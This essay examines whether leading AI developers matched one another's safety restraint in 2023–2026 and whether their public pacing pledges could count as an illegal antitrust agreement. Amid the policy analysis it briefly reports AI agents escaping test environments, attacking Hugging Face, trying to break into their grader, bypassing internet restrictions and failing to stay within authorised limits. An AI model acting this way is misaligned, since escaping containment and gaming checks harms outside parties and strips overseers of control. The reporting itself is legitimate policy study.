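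Developers also have good reasons to withhold information from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic had judged that AI progress was speeding up by less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed.

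Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's review, and it withheld some forecasts from the public because they could help other developers move faster. An outside evaluator may be able to tell competitors whether a promise is being kept without revealing how the models work. But METR and Anthropic could both see the figures and still disagreed about a threshold that Anthropic had written, so access alone would not settle whether a competitor had met a condition.

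Where Anthropic announced in November that it had met this threshold also suggests that competitors were not the main audience. Zinner found the announcement in an amended share prospectus, but not in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the original prospectus, two weeks earlier, the company had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In a first amendment, it added that this had already happened. Companies write such passages mainly because investors can sue over misleading ones. Competitors can also read a prospectus, and the risk of lawsuits may lead them to trust it more, as in the Valassis case.

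The evidence supports both readings, to degrees that vary by clause. Marginal risk is enough to explain OpenAI's 2025 clause. Anthropic's appendix does more than explain, because it openly states that it is meant to affect how competitors behave. The June statement comes closest to an invitation, though competitors could not have acted on it without first solving the problem of verification.

### Publication under California's SB 53

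Since the start of 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates similar duties, as does the EU's code of practice for the companies that have signed it. Under these rules, developers still choose most of what their frameworks promise.

This should make the promises more believable, because a developer can be fined for ignoring its framework. But the fine is small. Gallagher gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, at a time when OpenAI was worth $730 billion. A developer can also change a promise it no longer likes. SB 53 requires it to publish a significant revision within 30 days and explain the reasons, so competitors at least learn that the promise no longer holds.

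SB 53 has less effect on the clauses about competitors than on the rest. OpenAI said only that it *might* adjust its requirements, so it wouldn't break that promise by leaving them unchanged. Anthropic makes a firmer commitment, saying it "will" delay in certain situations, but does so in a document it calls voluntary. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a similar criticism, that it contains nothing binding about models used inside the company.

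Karnofsky's point about pressure helps explain the second document. If people were already tempted to decide that a model had not reached a strict threshold, the threat of a fine would tempt them more. A company can avoid this problem by making its legal promises vague. Competitors then have a detailed policy that the company can abandon without a fine, and an enforceable one that gives little detail about what the company will hold back.

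Legal requirements to publish a safety framework also make the framework's existence less informative to competitors. When publishing was voluntary, a developer that published showed some willingness to let others judge its conduct. Now a developer with no interest in coordinating must publish too, so competitors have to look at the details, especially any promise that goes beyond the legal minimum.

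They also have to look at how the developer interprets its own words. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and classed its cybersecurity capability as "High". Critics said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. According to Gallagher, it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

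That same month Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied to the updated system, then said that Google had done additional ones.

Gallagher concludes that rules written by the companies will converge on the weakest. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks SB 53 may be right not to dictate the content of the rules, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. The two views are partly compatible, since an independent body, rather than companies or legislators, could write the standards or settle disputes about them. No such body existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex,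 so a competitor wondering whether OpenAI had kept its promise had to choose between OpenAI's interpretation and its critics'.

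## Whether AI developers have matched one another's restraint

Between 2023 and 2026, the leading AI developers often took similar precautions within weeks or months of one another. They may have been matching each other's restraint, but the same pattern would appear if each had responded separately to the same accident or government request (the common-shock problem again). There are too few developers and episodes for the statistical methods economists used on the airlines to help much. Some details can still help distinguish the two explanations, such as whether a follower copied the leader's particular choice or was already planning something similar.

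The table lists the main episodes. It uses the dates on which companies announced a step, because outsiders seldom know when one began.

| Episode | First mover | Who followed, and how soon | Who did not, or did less | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google DeepMind after 8, Meta and xAI after about 17 | Several companies that promised a framework at Seoul | Government requests and summit deadlines |
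| Precautions against biological misuse | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI after 8 weeks, Google after 10 | xAI, at first | Models reached similar abilities at about the same time |
| Holding back models with strong hacking skills | Anthropic, early 2026 | OpenAI and Google in September | OpenAI and Google for the first half of the year | A White House plan to vet models |
| Training pauses | OpenAI, August 2026 | Anthropic within two weeks, on a smaller scale | No similar pause reported at Google or xAI | Each company had its own security incidents |
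| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, 12 September 2026 | OpenAI pledged the same on the same day | Other chief executives offered support, with fewer specifics | Private talks, public alarm, the White House accord |
| Delayed training of the next model | Anthropic, October 2026 | No reported match by early December | OpenAI and Google released new models in November | Not applicable |

### Frameworks and the summit calendar

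OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Both used the same basic design as Anthropic's, and the three companies are unlikely to have arrived at it without looking at one another's work.

Governments influenced the timing of developers' safety frameworks more than rivals did. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten days of that month, though xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic had published its own seventeen months earlier, so if the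 four had simply been following Anthropic, they could have published at any time since then.

Even with a deadline, some companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not publish a safety framework. Twenty eventually signed, but METR later counted only twelve companies with a published framework.

The clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if competitors were careless also spread quickly, from Anthropic in October 2024 to Google DeepMind and OpenAI within about six months. Governments had not asked for these clauses at any summit, so a government deadline cannot explain them. The companies may have copied one another, or each may have reasoned independently that relaxing its safeguards would add little risk if competitors had already relaxed theirs. Either way, the companies' policies came to share exceptions as well as restraints.

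### Precautions in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and new filters against helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but could no longer rule it out. Eight weeks later OpenAI applied its own "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online, though it said it had no definitive evidence that they were necessary. At the start of August Google reported that one of its Gemini models had reached an early-warning level for biological weapons.

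OpenAI would probably have introduced the safeguards in 2025 even without Anthropic's example. In February, three months before Anthropic acted, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its decision looks like a match because it rested on the same unusual reasoning as Anthropic's, that uncertainty was enough to act on, and Anthropic's example may have made it harder for OpenAI to wait for proof.

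xAI released Grok 4 that July without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and in August xAI published a report that described filters for biological and chemical weapons. That is better evidence for the effect of criticism than for companies quietly watching and following one another.

The next year, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking skills. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had waited from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in presenting the delay as a sacrifice, but if he is right, competitors used the time to catch up. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February, and critics disputed whether it had the safeguards that OpenAI's framework required.

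By September the other two companies were also restricting releases. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations and reserved the model's full hacking capabilities for a few testers. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026).

Government plans may also explain this caution. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote on 19 August that frontier development seemed "sort of paused" although the companies had no formal agreement. He added that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. A company that expects this vetting has good reason to start with a small group of users, whatever its competitors do.

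Google showed restraint with Argon but kept releasing other models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

### Two training pauses and a letter

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them. OpenAI then began a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*.

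On 31 August Anthropic disclosed a narrower pause. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic could have been following OpenAI, but it had its own reasons to pause. Claude models had also escaped from tests that Anthropic had meant to seal off and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two pauses overlapped because the companies had similar accidents that summer, and neither company made its pause depend on the other's.

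Meanwhile, employees of several developers began to speak publicly about slowing down together. Their statement of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was eventually signed by 1,171 people, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. It said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research.

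One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need ways to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The student sellers in groups of three seem to have lacked this. A joint statement can do more to create it than separate statements can. But the signatories were employees, and most could not commit their companies to anything.

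### The exchange of 12 September

Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate with one another. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did.

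Sam Altman replied the same day. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes him as calling evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and saying "we will do the same". Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and announced a code of conduct for his company's own models.

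OpenAI's pledge is the clearest match in the record. It came within a day of Anthropic's commitment, referred to it directly, and used almost the same words. But neither pledge required anyone to slow down, since a company can build models at full speed while evaluators watch. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman and Musk did not endorse the whole plan.

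The companies may also have reached this position partly in private. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said a few days later that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on AI safety for several weeks, according to a report carried by The Indian Express. Altman said that pacing had also been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. The companies could therefore have been announcing what they already understood about one another, as the vitamin makers did after their private meetings, although nothing shows that Anthropic and OpenAI discussed these pledges in advance.

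Critics doubted the motives of the people involved. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can benefit if everyone slows down equally, because its competitors then take longer to catch up. IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reported that Anthropic was buying data centre capacity from Musk, which gave him a business reason to be friendly. OpenAI's support is harder to explain by self-interest if OpenAI was behind in the race.

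Meta was less enthusiastic. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, but said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta could thus hold a model back without accepting that others should do the same, and its delay also shows that a company can show restraint without following anyone.

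### The rest of September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay. The release did not break his pledge, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. But it gave competitors no sign of restraint.

OpenAI did stop some work that week. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal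 safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic and Google did not announce similar steps in response, but they had less reason to than a petrol station has when its rival raises prices. The rival's increase shows that both could charge more, whereas shelving a faulty model shows mainly that the model was faulty. OpenAI later said the September pause had done real harm to its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), and if so, OpenAI bore that harm largely alone. By late November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least some of the paused work must have resumed.

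On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This provision is close to Amodei's first step but does not mention employee-like access. The accord brought in Meta and xAI, which had made no such pledge on 12 September, but it also makes later appointments of evaluators harder to interpret, because a company that admits evaluators in November may be matching Anthropic or keeping a promise it made to the president.

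### Whether the companies admitted their evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after its pledge, that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy that has a separate commercial partnership with the company. Both have more limited access than METR.

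OpenAI took 65 days to announce agreements with outside organisations. In early October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was still finalising contracts. On 16 November it announced the agreements, which were with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. California had sued OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

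The table compares the fullest arrangement with evaluators at each company where the terms are public. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
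|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for testing four agreed claims |
| Conversations with staff | Part of a role modelled on an employee's | Free only with approved employees; otherwise Apollo must involve OpenAI first |
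| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |

Anthropic has largely carried out its pledge, while OpenAI has carried out part of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord but not Altman's pledge of 12 September, and feared that the company was retreating to the accord, which was the weaker promise.

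Both negotiations probably faced some pressure towards the same terms. Reuters had reported that both companies at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible. If OpenAI was watching, it could have offered the same terms a month later, but it did not. The speed of OpenAI's original pledge was therefore a poor guide to how closely it would match Anthropic's terms.

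### A delay that nobody has matched

Anthropic's most expensive step, delaying the pretraining of a new model, may be the one that competitors have copied least. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Tech Trenches traces the first public sign of the delay to Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October, in which the company said it had recently decided to delay pretraining "for more than a month". On 30 November Amodei said that pretraining had slipped from November to January at the earliest.

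He said that Anthropic wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time.

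Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had also paused some model launches and would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

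The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic was moving. METR had recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. If progress stopped completely for six weeks and ran at double the old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, Anthropic would still make as much progress that year as it used to make in 92 weeks.

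Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours on 30 November. They proposed instead a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. Published accounts of their statement describe the September pause but no new one. A few days is too short to judge a response to the essay, but OpenAI and Google had had five weeks since the prospectus. In that time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, said had received remarkably positive feedback.

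These releases do not prove that the two companies ignored Anthropic's delay. They had probably trained both models before the prospectus appeared. If either company had postponed its next training run in November, its releases might not show the effect until well into 2027.

Anthropic's example could speed up its competitors. Amodei believes that leading the industry helps Anthropic move others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing ahead to set an example also encourages others to race. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, during the training delay.

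### What a competitor can see

A developer can see when a competitor releases a model, who may use it and how much it costs. It can also test the model and read its system card, a document in which the competitor describes the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, an exercise OpenAI called the first of its kind. Each company learned something its competitor might not have chosen to publicise. Anthropic's tests, for example, raised concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among other models.

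The experiment also showed how easily such access can end. The results appeared in August 2025, the same month Anthropic cut OpenAI off from its tools over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms of use, as Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reported. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to inspect one another's models, but a company may reasonably suspect that they are also looking for ideas.

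Tests of finished models miss much of what developers have promised to restrain. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose too early in development for such tests to have caught it. A company can also use a model internally for months before releasing it, including to help build the next one. Competitors cannot directly observe this internal use, or when a training run starts, how much computing power it uses or why it stops.

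Rivals also can't easily tell when a pause ends. Two weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run, The Indian Express still described the run as reportedly on hold. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for its next model, so outsiders can't confirm that January is six weeks later than planned. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because the company decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt.

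As in the earlier pricing example, restraint is harder to sustain the longer cheating stays hidden. A developer that promised to postpone pretraining but secretly went ahead might gain several months before its competitors saw the resulting model. Competitors could also wrongly conclude that a developer had cheated if it released a model trained before the promise, much as a car dealer may blame falling sales on a rival that has not cut its prices.

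This may be why companies have most clearly matched one another on steps that competitors can see, such as publishing frameworks, restricting releases and pledging to admit evaluators. But visible steps are also more likely to be recorded. If Google had quietly postponed a training run in November, it would not appear in the table. Companies also have more reason to announce a pause than its end.

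Evaluators embedded in AI companies could make training more visible. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in principle it could confirm that each had paused without telling either how the other trains its models. But its current task at OpenAI is narrower. It is due to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Anthropic also counts computing and training information among the details it cannot share publicly.

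Another possibility is to use perplexity figures, which OpenAI has published and asked other developers to publish too. OpenAI suggested that they could help pace development. If Anthropic published its figures, a real delay in pretraining should eventually appear as a period without improvement. For a fair comparison, the companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text, and the figures would still not reveal unpublished models.

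## Whether public pledges to slow AI development count as an agreement

Embedded evaluators and shared measures of progress would help AI developers trust one another to hold back. But to an antitrust lawyer, checking that rivals are holding back is also part of how a cartel works. Some customers argue that the leading developers have already made an illegal agreement in public.

### The subscribers' case

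On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company that makes Grok, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other US subscribers to these services.

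The plaintiffs think the coordination largely took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They trace its origins to the July statement in which senior staff at several developers asked for help slowing down together (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). The July statement is weaker evidence of an agreement between companies because it came from employees.

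The plaintiffs say a subscription is worth less if models improve more slowly than they would under competition. If a better model arrives six weeks late, a subscriber paying $20 a month spends about $28 on the older model in the meantime and loses the extra value of the better one. That lost value is hard to measure, and the plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement caused the delay. They sued six days after the essay, before any slowdown it caused could have made much difference to subscribers.

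The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety. His warning is consistent with an objection to who makes the decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that subscribers lose out when progress slows.

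SpaceXAI tried to separate the claims against it from the rest of the case and invoked arbitration, where a private arbitrator rather than a court decides the dispute. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision concerned who would be in the case and did not address whether anyone had conspired. A motion to dismiss would test whether the plaintiffs have described an agreement, but no ruling on one had been reported by mid-November.

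### Two meanings of "agree"

Altman's reply to Amodei began "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". In ordinary English, people agree when they hold the same opinion, but under Section 1, companies agree when they commit themselves to a common scheme. The plaintiffs need to show that Altman and the others made such a commitment, not just that they shared an opinion.

Anyone suing over the pledges would have one advantage over the subscribers in *Twombly*, who had to infer an agreement mainly from what the telephone companies had done. Here the replies came within hours, addressed a specific proposal, and came from people who could speak for their companies. But most of the replies were opinions about what the industry should do. The clearest commitment was Altman's promise to admit evaluators as Anthropic had, and admitting evaluators does not limit what a company can build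 or sell. Anthropic had also promised to admit them whatever its competitors did, so OpenAI could make the same promise without the two companies exchanging anything.

Amodei proposed limits on the pace of development as a second step for companies to agree on later. None of the replies gave a date, a model size or a rate of progress, so it would be hard to tell a judge what OpenAI would have to do to keep its side of the bargain. Valassis, by contrast, told its rival exactly which prices it meant to return to. Evan Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the rivals "endorsed variations" of the proposal, which also suggests that they had not settled on a single plan.

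The plaintiffs could answer that an agreement does not need precise terms. In *United States v. Foley*, the estate agents only talked about the need to charge more and indicated that they intended to. The exchange of 12 September looks somewhat similar, except that it was about slowing down. But the estate agents spoke privately about their own prices and had no public reason to do so, whereas employees, governments and investors want to know whether AI companies think development is too fast.

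The companies' later conduct also weakens the claim. No competitor is known to have matched Anthropic's training delay, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own security failures. A company can break the law by making an agreement it never carries out, but if the rivals did not slow down together, the plaintiffs have less reason to read the companies' statements as a commitment and will struggle to show any loss.

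The claim therefore looks weak on the public record. It might still survive a motion to dismiss, as the case over airline baggage fees did before the airlines won it years later.

If Amodei made an offer that nobody accepted, the FTC could in principle still treat the essay as an invitation to collude under Section 5. Harrington would probably be sympathetic to that reading, given his view of public recommendations. But his argument that such recommendations tell investors nothing new is weaker here, because it was not obvious that the head of a leading AI company wanted the whole industry to slow down. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so the subscribers cannot sue under it.

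### What private talks could add

In September, OpenAI's lobbyist, Chris Lehane, described the company's private safety work with Anthropic and Google. The plaintiffs could cite that work as a possible explanation for how several chief executives came to respond so quickly.

However, an opportunity to conspire does not prove that rivals did so, and they can have lawful reasons to talk. Lehane cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies cooperating on safety, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The example is fair, but airlines' fare filings also show that companies that cooperate on safety may still collude on fares.

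The developers had private contacts before the September talks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a report that the same three companies were working together to stop Chinese firms from copying their technology. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, declined to comment on that work but said his staff monitored collaboration between AI companies.

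The content of the talks matters more than the fact that they happened. If OpenAI warned Google about a new way to break into a data centre, the plaintiffs would struggle to object. If OpenAI told Google when it planned to release its next model, and Google then postponed its own, the plaintiffs would have evidence similar to the Delta documents in the baggage-fee case, plus a private conversation between the companies. Nothing public shows which of these is closer to what happened. The plaintiffs may get to see the companies' messages if the case reaches discovery, but under *Twombly* they first have to give reasonable grounds to expect evidence of an agreement.

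Lehane's remark also connects only three of the four defendants to the talks. The fourth is SpaceXAI, and the case against it depends more on Musk's endorsement, "Dario is right".

### Asking for a waiver

Amodei recognized the antitrust problem, writing that the government did not have to take part in discussions between developers but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Altman, by contrast, said he would welcome consistent federal rules but that the company could start giving people confidence in the industry's safety without "an anti-trust exemption or legislation".

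The request itself is almost certainly lawful. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, from Supreme Court cases in 1961 and 1965, companies may jointly ask the government for a rule or an exemption, even one that would hurt their competitors. The plaintiffs accept this, so they do not base their case on the request.

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which shields petitions to the government from antitrust law, does not protect companies that agree to restrain competition while they wait for the government's answer. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to take court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher fees, but not to stop work together to get them. By the same reasoning, AI companies may ask the government for permission to slow down together, but the request would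 not excuse them if they had already agreed to do it.

The 1965 ruling also lets a judge admit lobbying as evidence of what companies intended. Amodei's request could help either side. The plaintiffs could say he knew the plan was legally risky, while Anthropic could say that a company asking permission to hold talks has not yet agreed to anything in those talks. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, because it suggests OpenAI meant to act without permission. But the remark is ambiguous, since a company can build confidence by giving evaluators access, which requires no agreement with anyone.

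The waiver had little support in Washington. The Indian Express reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone "should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy. He worried that large developers would use regulation to keep out new competitors while the exemption freed them from competing with one another, a combination he called "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to the French technology site Clubic. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

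Several former officials thought the companies did not need an antitrust exemption. A law firm's note on Mondaq quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, as saying that "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security" is already legal and that AI firms do not have to coordinate to make safe products. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous or defective products. On this view, a company that thinks its model is dangerous should not release it. That is sound advice for a faulty product, but it does not address Amodei's concern that a developer acting alone will fall behind one that takes less care.

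It also became less clear how narrow the request was. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the Antitrust Division as the Justice Department's third-ranking official, said on 17 September that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" covering a coordinated slowdown. Permission for safety conversations would let developers compare how their models escaped from tests, while permission for a joint slowdown would let them decide together how fast to build new ones.

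Regulators could not have granted full protection anyway. They can promise not to bring a case, but state attorneys general and customers, such as the four subscribers, could still sue. Only Congress can create a new exemption from the Sherman Act.

### Could safety justify an agreement?

If the plaintiffs proved an agreement, the court would have to decide whether to treat it as illegal per se or examine its effects under the rule of reason. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argued in June that the answer depends largely on how a pause is designed. He starts from a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models once they are notified. They resume when they have met defined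 safety thresholds.

Such a scheme could take several forms:

- **Voluntary pauses.** Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because there is no agreement.
- **Contracts with a shared auditor.** Each developer promises the auditor, but not its rivals, that it will pause when told to. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still stop another's work.
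- **A formal agreement between developers.** They promise one another to stop, which a court could treat as an agreement to limit output and condemn per se.

The September statements are closest to the voluntary form. The published terms for METR's position inside both Anthropic and OpenAI cover access and reporting but do not include a power to stop work, although the arrangement may look like the start of the second form. Felstead points out a difficulty with going further. A pause works better if developers make firm commitments, notify one another, check compliance and penalise cheating, but each of these would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement and its terms.

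Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about college football, for the rule that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. The Court did not apply that rule to the NCAA because sports teams cannot produce a league without agreeing on some things. It examined the NCAA's limits on televised games and still struck them down. AI developers would have a harder time persuading a court to make the same exception for them, since they can and do make models without agreeing on anything.

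Pledges to slow AI development might be illegal even if they escape the per se rule. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended an ethical rule against competitive bidding by arguing that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful in their industry. The subscribers rely on much the same principle. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

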